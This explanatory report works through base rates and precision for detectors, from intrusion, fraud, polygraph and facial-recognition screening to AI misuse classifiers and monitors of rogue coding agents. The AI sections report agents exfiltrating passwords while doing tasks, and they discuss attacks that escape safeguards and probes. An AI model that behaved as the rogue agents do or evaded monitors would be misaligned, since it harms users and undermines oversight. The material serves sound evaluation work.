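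The probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the system refused about one in 110 of those, or 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, says the system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the first published version. The summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts refusals among all queries. Either way, the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%.

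The cascades clearly reduced compute, but not only by having two stages. The first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier, but an updated second-stage classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself. The evidence that cascades reduced refusals is weaker. Anthropic compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% it reported for the first version in 2025, but the previous-generation system in the table refused only 0.073%, and the single classifier refused fewer queries than the final cascade. The lowest weakness rate is based on one weakness found in about 198,000 attempts, so it is not statistically distinguishable from any of the other rates in that column.

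Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the probe and a separate classifier make the same errors. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and averaging the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers. The tests used attempts to get past the safeguards, so the results show that the probe and the classifier miss different attacks, but not whether they wrongly flag different harmless queries, which is what precision depends on. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their design with OpenAI's, whose first stage checks whether a conversation is about biology at all, much like selecting the higher-risk group above.

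*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind cascade for detecting requests for help with cyber attacks. A probe decides the cases that score below a low threshold or above a high one, and the rest go to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On their own, the probe and the larger model each missed 8.6% of short attack requests, and they wrongly flagged 0.7% and 0.3% of ordinary short prompts, respectively. Sending about 8% of cases to the larger model gave a lower combined error than using either alone, and a cascade could beat the larger model at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. However, the margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped.

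A good enough probe might reduce the need for a second stage. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe from Reflection AI that detected 93.1% of harmful segments in long conversations, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The researchers set both to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate sample. The probe slowed the service's output by 0.6% when it ran on an extra processor and by 4.8% when it shared one.

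The probe was better than the language model mainly at locating the harm. When Alfano and colleagues counted whole conversations, the probe detected 94.1% of the harmful ones and the language model 92.6%. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while the language model, which classified each session as a whole, flagged 0.03%. A second stage could therefore still help remove false alarms.

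### People as a second check

Human reviewers, like detectors, have a sensitivity and a false-positive rate, and both can change with the share of positives among the cases they see. Many companies that send alarms to reviewers still treat the reviewers' verdicts as the truth.

People miss more targets in visual search when targets are rare, which psychologists call the **low-prevalence effect**. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the first experiment, which Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005. Misses rose from 7% to 30% when they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. Later studies found the effect with baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.

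*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change, so the effect works like a higher threshold. The true average may be smaller, since small studies reported larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. Most of the comparisons used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, so they are weaker evidence about rarer targets. In breast screening, only three or four women in 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

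The prevalence a reviewer faces is the precision of the alarms. Misuse makes up 8.3% of the example detector's alarms, compared with 0.1% of all conversations, so the detector should make the reviewer's task easier. Reading differs from visual search, but the 2005 miss rates give a rough idea of how many cases reviewers could miss. If they missed 7%, they would confirm 837 of the 900 cases in the queue, and if they missed 30%, only 630. The task is hardest in an audit of unflagged conversations, where only about one in 10,000 involves misuse.

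**Alarm fatigue** is the tendency to pay less attention to alarms when most of them are false. Experiments on visual search don't test it directly, but they suggest two ways it could arise. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for rare or common targets and traced most misses of rare ones to lapses of attention. Feedback may also contribute, since Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they had been right. A reviewer who correctly dismisses 11 of every 12 alarms, and is told so each time, may learn to dismiss the true one too.

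Withholding feedback also has a risk. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted items that varied gradually between two categories. As one category became rarer, people without feedback began to include borderline items in it that they had previously left out. Reviewers could likewise start to confirm harmless conversations as misuse.

Adding a second reviewer may not help, perhaps because both see the same low prevalence and adjust the same way. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together. Of these, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms.

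A company can do something similar by planting known cases of misuse in the queue and telling reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that this reduced misses, but mainly for the kind of target they had planted. The planted cases should therefore cover every kind of misuse that matters. If they are as hard to spot as real ones, the company can also use them to estimate its reviewers' sensitivity.

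### Repeated tests when any alarm counts

Extra checks raise precision only if more than one of them must flag a case. If a single alarm is enough, every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. With n independent checks, each with a false-positive rate f, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)^n. At the example detector's rate of 1%, this chance reaches 50% after 69 checks.

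In *Cumulative Incidence of False-Positive Results in Repeated, Multimodal Cancer Screening* (2009), Croswell, Kramer and colleagues measured this accumulation in people aged 55 to 74. Over three years, participants could have up to 14 tests for several cancers. The tests included chest X-rays, bowel examinations and blood tests.

| After 14 tests | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false positive | 60.4% | 48.8% |
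| An invasive procedure because of a false positive | 28.5% | 22.1% |

If the tests had been independent and equally reliable, false-positive rates of 6.4% per test for men and 4.7% for women would have produced these totals. But a harmless condition that triggers one false positive may trigger another at the next visit. Such repeats concentrate the errors in fewer people, so the actual average rate per test was probably higher.

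False alarms also add up when a monitor checks each part of a long conversation. At the setting that caught 93.1% of harmful segments, Reflection AI's probe flagged 0.8% of the segments in entirely harmless conversations, but 5.4% of those conversations had at least one flag. Because one false alarm can interrupt a user's work, Alfano and colleagues set their threshold by the share of whole conversations flagged.

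A company that runs many checks on each case can make each check stricter. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 1% over 14 independent checks, each needs a false-positive rate of about 0.07%. The company can also wait for a second alarm before acting. If each of the 14 checks has a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 13%, but the chance of two or more is only 0.8%. Waiting helps much less when the same harmless feature causes a false alarm in every check.

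## Worked cases: intrusion, fraud and security screening

Detectors of computer intruders, card fraud, spies and wanted people all look for rare targets, but the share of their alarms that are correct ranges from under 1% to over 99%. Differences in the base rate explain only part of that range.

### Computer intrusions

An intrusion detector reads a computer's activity log and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson applied the base-rate calculation to such detectors. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), added a comparison with published test results.

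Axelsson imagined a small office with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log entries ("audit records") a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000. He then treated every ten records as one "event", so the detector judges 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions, and the base rate stays the same.

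| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision if the detector catches every intrusion | Precision if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Axelsson gives the first figure as 66%. (The 1999 version has the misprint "0.66%", but he also calls it "about two thirds" in the same sentence.) He concluded that the false-positive rate limits an intrusion detector's usefulness much more than the detection rate does, and should be no higher than about 1 in 100,000.

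That target depends on how many false alarms the office's one security officer will tolerate. Axelsson assumed the officer would accept half the alarms being false. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would already have lost trust in the device at that rate.

Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate was also a guess. If the office had one intrusion a month instead of two a day, a detector that caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would raise about 30 false alarms for each true one, and its precision would be 3%.

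His choice of unit makes the target look harder than it is. Suppose the detector judged blocks of 1,000 records instead of ten. Two of the day's 1,000 blocks would contain an intrusion, a base rate of 0.2%. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would give the same 67% precision, and the officer would still get two true alarms and one false one a day. Using larger blocks doesn't in itself make the task easier, because each block gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

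The unit also affects what counts as a true alarm. A detector that judged single records, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, would raise ten false alarms a day and up to 20 true ones. That is again a precision of 67%, but the 20 true alarms would come from only two intrusions, so the officer would investigate two real attacks and up to ten false leads. Axelsson conceded that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" of the unit. He recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions a detector should find, which avoids the problem if both are counted by incident.

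Few real detectors met the target. Axelsson checked three published sets of test results against it and found several systems whose false-positive rates were ten to 1,000 times too high. He estimated that between one in ten and one in 1,000 of their alarms would be right. These systems included all the anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual for a user or computer. The best detector in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military research agency, came close to the target. It was a signature detector, which looks for known patterns of attack.

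The DARPA result is weak evidence about real networks because the traffic was simulated. When the testers introduced attacks that were new to the detectors, detection rates fell sharply but false alarms did not increase. Axelsson suspected that false alarms did not increase because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless traffic. By the rule of three, 300,000 harmless events without a false alarm would show a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. The office in Axelsson's example produces that many events in three days, but three days of traffic would not include the software updates and new habits that cause false alarms later.

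### Waiting for a second signal

The officer doesn't have to act on the first alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) starts from the same problem, that few users are hackers, and calculates how long to wait before acting on a signal. Because the best policy is hard to apply in many situations, the paper also derives a simpler "myopic" one. In simulations, it did better than several common rules, including acting after a fixed number of alarms.

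The odds form shows why waiting for a second alarm can help. The worst detector in the table catches 70% of intrusions and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which gives a likelihood ratio of 700. One alarm therefore raises the probability of an intrusion from 0.002% to 1.4%. If the same user sets off a second alarm and the errors are independent, the probability rises to 91%.

But waiting gives a real intruder more time to do damage, and it works only if the intruder does something else that the detector can see. In Axelsson's scenario, each attack is over within one event, so there is no second signal. He noted that someone using a stolen password would probably leave traces in many more records. Waiting works much better against that kind of intruder. Waiting also fails when the same harmless activity, such as an administrator's nightly backup, keeps setting off the alarm.

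### Payment fraud

Researchers often test fraud detectors on a public set of 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues used it in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* (2015). Of these payments, 492 were fraudulent, so the base rate is 0.17%, or about 1 in 580. That is about 86 times the base rate of intrusions in Axelsson's office.

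With its usual error rates, the example detector would catch 443 of the frauds and wrongly flag 2,843 legitimate payments, giving a precision of 13%. For half its alarms to be right, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.16%. This is a much easier target than Axelsson's, although fraud is still rare.

A later paper by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), describes how card companies deal with false alarms. Investigators can check only a small number of alerts a day, usually by contacting the cardholder. The paper therefore judges a detector by its precision among the highest-ranked cards, which is the review-capacity rule from earlier. It counts cards rather than payments, so catching a thief who used one card five times counts as one success. Investigators learn quickly whether the alerts they checked were right. For other payments,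 they have to wait for customers to report fraud, and unnoticed fraud stays in the data as a legitimate payment.

The precision of money-laundering alerts is harder to measure, because often nobody finds out whether a flagged transaction was criminal. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated only about 10% of the suspicious transaction reports they received. That figure doesn't measure precision, because some of the other 90% may have described real crimes that nobody had time to pursue, and some of the investigations may have found nothing. It also excludes the many software alerts that bank staff dismiss before sending any report.

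### Polygraph tests of employees

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. Some US government agencies use it to screen employees for spies. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council worked through a hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. The base rate is therefore 0.1% of employees.

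The council assumed an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, higher than it thought polygraph screening was likely to achieve. It calculated the results at two thresholds.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
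| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the first threshold, the agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. At the second, it would investigate only 41, but eight of the ten spies would pass. Raising the threshold increases precision tenfold but still leaves about 20 loyal employees under suspicion for every spy flagged.

No other threshold avoids the problem, because the reactions of truthful and deceptive people overlap too much. The council concluded that the test was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It accepted that polygraphs might deter some spies and prompt confessions, but these benefits depend on what employees believe about the test, so they are little evidence that an employee who fails is a spy. Passing is also weak evidence of innocence. At the stricter threshold, an employee who passes has a 0.08% chance of being a spy,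 only slightly below the 0.1% chance for an untested employee.

### Live facial recognition

In live facial recognition, police cameras scan the faces of people who walk past, and software compares each face with photographs on a watchlist. If the similarity score passes a threshold, the system alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. Each scanned face is one case, and the positive class is the faces of people on the watchlist.

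The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every use of the force's live facial recognition system in London from 6 January to 16 October 2026. Its rows add up to 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces and 2,878 alerts, 17 of which officers confirmed as false. Precision was therefore about 99.4%, with about one false alert per 273,000 faces.

The base rate is uncertain because the police do not record the people the system missed. About one face in 1,600 produced a true alert, so at least that share belonged to people on the watchlist. That minimum is below the base rate of spies in the polygraph example, yet nearly every alert is right because the system's false-positive rate is thousands of times lower than the polygraph's.

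A high threshold accounts for some of this. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports that tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, suggested a false alert for about one face in 6,000 at a threshold of 0.60 and produced none at 0.64. The police used 0.64 in every 2026 deployment. A rate of one in 6,000 would have produced about 770 false alerts. If the number of true alerts had stayed the same, precision would have been 79%. A lower threshold would probably also have found more wanted people, but we can't tell from the record how many.

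The watchlist's size also limits false alerts. The list usually had 17,000 to 19,000 entries, so the 17 errors came from roughly 80 billion comparisons between a face and an entry. If the police made the list ten times as long and each comparison kept the same error rate, about one face in 27,000 would trigger a false alert. Precision would stay the same only if the people added were as likely to walk past the cameras as those already on the list.

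Officers provide a second check on the system's alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the system scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and raised ten false alerts. Officers spoke to six of the ten people for under five minutes each, did not stop the other four, and arrested none. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives a total of 2,077 alerts, so precision was 99.5%.

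### Objections to the police figures

The police describe those ten errors as a "false alert rate" of 0.0003%, meaning false alerts divided by faces scanned. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, objects that this figure hides how often an alert is wrong. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and raised eight alerts, seven of them false. Those seven false alerts amounted to 0.08% of the faces scanned but 87.5% of the alerts.

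The first figure is nearly equal to the false-positive rate, because few of the people scanned are on the watchlist. The second is the false discovery rate. By the group's count, about 85% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts up to May 2023 were false.

But that total combines very different periods. Of the 150 false alerts, 95 came from the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, which produced one true alert. From January 2022 to May 2023, the same table lists 19 alerts, three of them false. At the 2026 Carnival, the police recorded 221 alerts and one error.

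Big Brother Watch also says that the police have sometimes recorded an alert as true without stopping the person to check. The 2026 record lists about 50 "true" alerts as unconfirmed, and about 13 more are unclassified in the totals. If all of these were false, precision would still be about 97%. The objection would matter more if officers had also wrongly recorded many alerts as confirmed.

Another dispute is about who counts as a positive. Big Brother Watch (2025) complained that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The watchlist also includes people whom the police are monitoring, such as sex offenders under court orders, and an alert for one of them is correct even if the person has done nothing wrong. In the year to September 2025, 962 of the 2,077 alerts (46%) led to an arrest. In the 2026 record, the figure is about 52%. Only about half of the alerts lead to an arrest,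 although more than 99% identify the person correctly.

Errors may also affect some groups more than others. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in 2024–25 were black. The police replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. But ten cases can be enough to reveal a large difference. If a third of the people scanned had been black and everyone had faced the same risk of error, there would have been only about a 0.3% chance that eight or more of the ten were black. Whether the result is significant therefore depends on what share of the people scanned were black. An imbalance could come from the software or from the make-up of the watchlist, because a face is more likely to be mistaken for one that resembles it.

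None of these figures measures sensitivity. The police could measure it by adding volunteers' photographs to the watchlist, sending the volunteers past the cameras on an ordinary day, and counting how many set off an alert.

### A trial with almost no true alerts

A railway trial by the British Transport Police had a similar false-positive rate but a precision of zero. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the force had scanned over 330,000 faces and the system had raised one alert, which was false. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that by September the force had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with still only one false match and no arrests directly from the system.

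At the Metropolitan Police's rate of true alerts, 330,000 faces would have produced about 200 true alerts. The false-positive rate doesn't explain the difference, because one error in 330,000 faces is as good as the Metropolitan Police's record. Either very few people on the watchlist passed the cameras, or the system failed to recognise them, and the counts are not enough to tell which. If a force published only its false alerts per face, the two operations would appear equally accurate.

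### Why precision differed

The number of false alarms per true alarm makes the cases comparable even though their units differ. The error rates in the first four rows are assumptions, and the last row shows actual counts.

| Case | Base rate | False-positive rate | False alarms per true alarm | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions, 70% detection | 0.002% | 0.001% | 0.7 | 58% |
| Card payments, example detector | 0.17% | 1% | 6.4 | 13% |
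| Polygraph, stricter threshold | 0.1% | 0.4% | 20 | 4.9% |
| Polygraph, looser threshold | 0.1% | 16% | 200 | 0.5% |
| Metropolitan Police facial recognition, 2026 | at least 0.06% | 0.0004% | 0.006 | 99.4% |

The ranking by precision depends on the false-positive rate as well as the base rate. Intrusions are the rarest target here, but Axelsson's precision figure is higher than the polygraph's because he assumed a false-positive rate so low that few detectors of his time could reach it. Card fraud is the most common target, but at a false-positive rate of 1% most fraud alarms would still be false.

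Facial recognition benefits from its narrow task of checking whether a face matches one of several thousand known photographs, because two strangers seldom look alike enough to pass a high threshold. A polygraph examiner looking for spies has only signs of stress, which loyal employees also show. An anomaly detector has a similar weakness, because harmless users often do unusual things. With both of these methods, a higher threshold removes some false alarms but also misses many of the targets, so a large improvement would need better evidence about each case.

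## Worked cases: misuse and safety incidents in AI services

AI companies run detectors on uploaded images, typed requests, and the actions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). The companies usually publish only some of the figures needed to calculate a detector's precision. Readers can sometimes calculate the rest, but often they can only work out a range of possible values for the precision.

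### Images of child sexual abuse

*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of finding images of child sexual abuse. Hash matching compares each upload with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. It cannot recognise new images, so platforms also use classifiers that estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. In November 2026, OpenAI released such a classifier, free to approved organisations. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US reporting hub, helped train and test it.

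Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also estimated that an image flagged by the classifier was about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the other two estimates. If the classifier flags the same number of abusive images but only 52% as many images in total, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.92.

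This calculation gives the change in precision but not the precision itself. The next table shows three possibilities for every 1,000 images the old tool flagged.

| Old precision | New precision | Old false alarms | New false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 950 | 470 |
| 25% | 48% | 750 | 270 |
| 50% | 96% | 500 | 20 |

The old precision cannot have been much above 52%, or the new one would exceed 100%. So at least about half of the old tool's flags were false. The comparison also doesn't measure sensitivity, because both tools may miss the same abusive images.

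Companies that tried the classifier early reported very different results. At fal, a platform for running image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the classifier works worse at invideo AI. Counting only high-confidence flags, as fal did, in effect sets a stricter threshold, which usually raises precision. A company might also agree that an image is abusive without banning the user, for example if the user was trying to report it.

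The two companies' base rates probably differ as well. Odds of 72 to 28 are 7.7 times as high as odds of 25 to 75. If both companies had used the same threshold and counted the same outcome, a base rate about eight times as high at fal would have produced the whole gap. A third company, SafetyKit, reported that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, but this figure is the classifier's sensitivity, not its precision.

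ROOST, which makes free moderation software, says in its post *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that organisations get the classifier only if they can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. A reviewer can therefore catch a false alarm before it leads to a false report, but the review takes time and may show an innocent user's private picture to a stranger.

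OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that describes how a company built and tested a model. Rodriguez and colleagues highlight its results by race. The classifier's main signal flagged 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Even with only 100 images per group, this gap would be too large to attribute to chance. The gap may differ for real uploads, because the test images may be unrepresentative and the tags use US racial categories, which do not measure physical appearance.

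OpenAI could not have found this gap by reviewing alarms, because the gap consists of cases that raised no alarm. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because their developers don't publish model cards.

### Cyber misuse

Alfano and colleagues report that Reflection AI's probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions. We can estimate the probe's precision by treating 93.1% as its sensitivity and 5% as its false-positive rate. If one session in 1,000 were harmful, one million sessions would produce 931 true alarms and 49,950 false ones, for a precision of 1.8%.

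This figure is only illustrative, because 93.1% is a share of passages and 5% is a share of whole sessions. Counting everything by session barely changes it, but the choice of harmless sessions changes it a lot. The next table shows the probe's precision at the same base rate for three sets of harmless sessions and two thresholds. The stricter threshold is meant to flag at most 1% of difficult harmless sessions.

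| Harmless sessions | Flagged at the 5% setting | Precision | Flagged at the 1% setting | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, sessions from deployment | 6.9% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Test set, all sources | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.98% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% | 14% | 0.09% | 47% |

The coding sessions contain no attacks, so the last row uses the sensitivity measured on the full test set (94.1% and 80.2% at the two settings). The 47% precision is also uncertain because it is based on three false alarms in 3,217 sessions. Precision could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 81%, depending on the true false-alarm rate.

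The deployment sessions are very unlikely to be a random sample of what users do, since 1,459 of the 3,277 in the test set contained a harmful passage. The coding sessions came from real programmers, most of whose work looks nothing like an attack. A service with many security professionals as customers would probably fall between the two, because these customers write attack code for legitimate reasons.

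The labels add further uncertainty. A language model labelled passages as harmful or harmless, and Alfano and colleagues left out those it could not clearly classify. Leaving out these doubtful cases probably makes the probe look better than it is, but errors in the remaining labels may make it look worse. The probe flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless sessions. When the researchers read the flagged passages from harmful sessions, many appeared to contain harm that the labelling model had missed.

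Attackers may also learn to avoid the probe. Alfano and colleagues took recorded attacks aimed at 88 kinds of harmful behaviour and replayed those that had got past the chat model's own safeguards. These successful attacks covered 77 of the 88 kinds, and for 16 of those 77, at least one attack also escaped the probe. The program that devised the attacks had never received feedback from the probe, so an attacker who could test attacks against it might evade it more often.

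### Misbehaving AI agents

An agent can also cause harm that its user never asked for, such as copying passwords to an outside server while tidying up some code. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors of such "rogue" behaviour on 216 runs by coding agents. The agent went rogue in 108 runs and did the same tasks properly in the other 108. The researchers then calculated precision at a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in their larger collection. The last column repeats the calculation at 0.1%.

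| Detector | Rogue runs caught | Clean runs flagged | Precision at 8.1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% | 1.7% |
| Text patterns, then the judge for unclear steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 13% | 0.17% |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 8.9% | 0.11% |
| 23 kinds of behaviour rule | 24.1% | 25.0% | 7.8% | 0.10% |

The behaviour rules flagged 26 rogue runs and 27 clean ones, so they were no better than picking runs at random. The text patterns flagged most rogue runs but nearly as many clean ones, so they were only slightly better than random.

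Felicia and colleagues present 60% as the judge's precision at a realistic base rate of 8.1%. They call that base rate conservative because other benchmarks report failure rates from 24% to 82%. But some of those benchmarks ask agents to do harmful things, so their rates are a poor guide to everyday work. The researchers also say they generated their runs partly because real rogue events are too rare for statistics. Such rarity suggests a base rate well below 8.1%. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 59 of every 60 alarms would be false.

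The false-positive rate is also uncertain. Six false alarms in 108 clean runs are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 12%, which puts the judge's precision between 42% and 80% at a base rate of 8.1%, and between 0.8% and 4% at a base rate of 0.1%. For at least half the alarms to be right at the lower base rate, the judge could flag no more than about one clean run in 1,050. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take more than 3,000 clean runs without a false alarm. The 108 clean runs were probably harder to judge than most, since each resembled a rogue run. The collection that gave the 8.1% base rate consists mainly of unrelated harmless runs, and the judge might flag fewer of those.

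Another language model, o4-mini, caught 88% of rogue runs and flagged only 0.9% of clean ones. Felicia and colleagues preferred GPT-4.1-mini for its balance of sensitivity and cost. But if o4-mini's false-positive rate held up in a larger test, its precision at a base rate of 0.1% would be about 9%, five times that of GPT-4.1-mini.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a harder task, in which a monitor must use only the early, innocent-looking steps of a plan to predict whether it will end in something unethical. Half the benchmark's plans are unethical, but the paper also gives precision at a base rate of 8%. The last column of the next table estimates precision at a base rate of 0.1%, using the error rates that the paper's figures imply. "With reasoning" means that the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

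| Monitor | Unethical plans missed | Precision at 8% | Precision at 0.1%, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% | No false alarms recorded |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 90% | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27% | 89% | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 52% | 88% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 45% | 83% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 45% | 0.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 35% | 0.6% |

The researchers called a monitor informative if it missed at most 25% of unethical plans and had at least 70% precision. No monitor in the table met both conditions. GPT-5.4 met them on plans set in universities, where it missed 22%, but not in the other four subject areas. Its perfect precision might fall at a lower base rate. Even if it had judged 1,000 ethical plans without a false alarm, its false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%, and its precision could be as low as 19% at a base rate of 0.1%.

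The paper reports that reasoning makes monitors worse, and it does lower the Qwen models' F1 scores on the balanced benchmark. Qwen3-8B's F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.63. But at a base rate of 8%, the figures in the table show its F1 rising from 0.54 to 0.66, because reasoning removes most of the false alarms. Reasoning doesn't help Qwen3-30B at either base rate, because the model misses many more plans and is no more precise.

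The 8% is also a stand-in for the rate at which models misbehave. It is roughly the share of malicious requests in logs of chatbot use, and *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that the two aren't the same.

### Threats of violence

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police. Automated tools flag conversations, and trained staff read the flagged ones in context. They pass the most serious cases on for deeper investigation. If OpenAI then finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies the police. The process resembles a classifier cascade with people in the later stages. The criteria are flexible enough to cover a user who has not named a target, a method or a time. This should catch more real plans, but it probably also leads to more mistaken reports.

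In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, how many concerned threats against specific people, which countries or agencies received them, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI also gave no number of users or conversations. Without outcomes, nobody outside the company can estimate precision. To estimate misses, someone would have to audit conversations that OpenAI did not refer, or at least estimate how many users plan violence, similar to the estimate OpenAI has published for signs of distress.

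It is hard to judge a detector's accuracy from the number of referrals alone. Suppose a service with 100 million users refers 200 of them for suspected plans of violence. Even if every referral were wrong, the false-positive rate would be only 0.0002% of users. If 20 users were planning violence, at most 10% of the referrals could be right. If 1,000 were, the service would have missed at least 800 of them.

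Outcomes would help, but they are hard to interpret. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or there may never have been a plan. An arrest shows only that the police took the threat seriously.

OpenAI said its referrals were disrupting violent plots, and it linked to news reports of two cases. One concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over a period of two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and then had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

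If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. If it is false, an innocent man lost almost two months of freedom and contact with his son because of what he typed to a chatbot. The cost rule for thresholds applies here, but people will disagree about how bad each error is. Someone who considers a missed killing 50 times as bad as a wrongful report should want a referral whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 2%, and would accept many mistaken reports. Someone who puts the ratio at five would wait until the probability reached 17%. The two errors also harm different people, so low total harm is little comfort to someone the company wrongly reports.

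Wrongful reports also take up police time, and officers who receive too many may stop taking them seriously. A company can use a lower threshold for milder steps, such as ending a conversation or suspending an account. OpenAI lets users appeal its enforcement decisions, and the share of appeals that succeed would give some indication of how often those decisions are wrong. This measure would be incomplete, because many innocent users never appeal, and people may not know that a company has reported them to the police.

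### What a company should publish

OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, with "relevant data" on how well its safeguards work. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to any particular figures. The next table lists the figures outsiders would need.

| What to publish | What others could then work out |
|---|---|
| The unit (image, session or user) and the definition of a positive case | Whether figures from different companies are comparable |
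| How many cases the detector examined and flagged at its usual threshold | The share flagged |
| How many randomly chosen alarms reviewers read, and how many they confirmed | Precision |
| How many randomly chosen unflagged cases they read, and how many were positive | Misses, sensitivity and the base rate |
| The same counts for each language, racial group or type of account | Whether the detector serves some groups worse |
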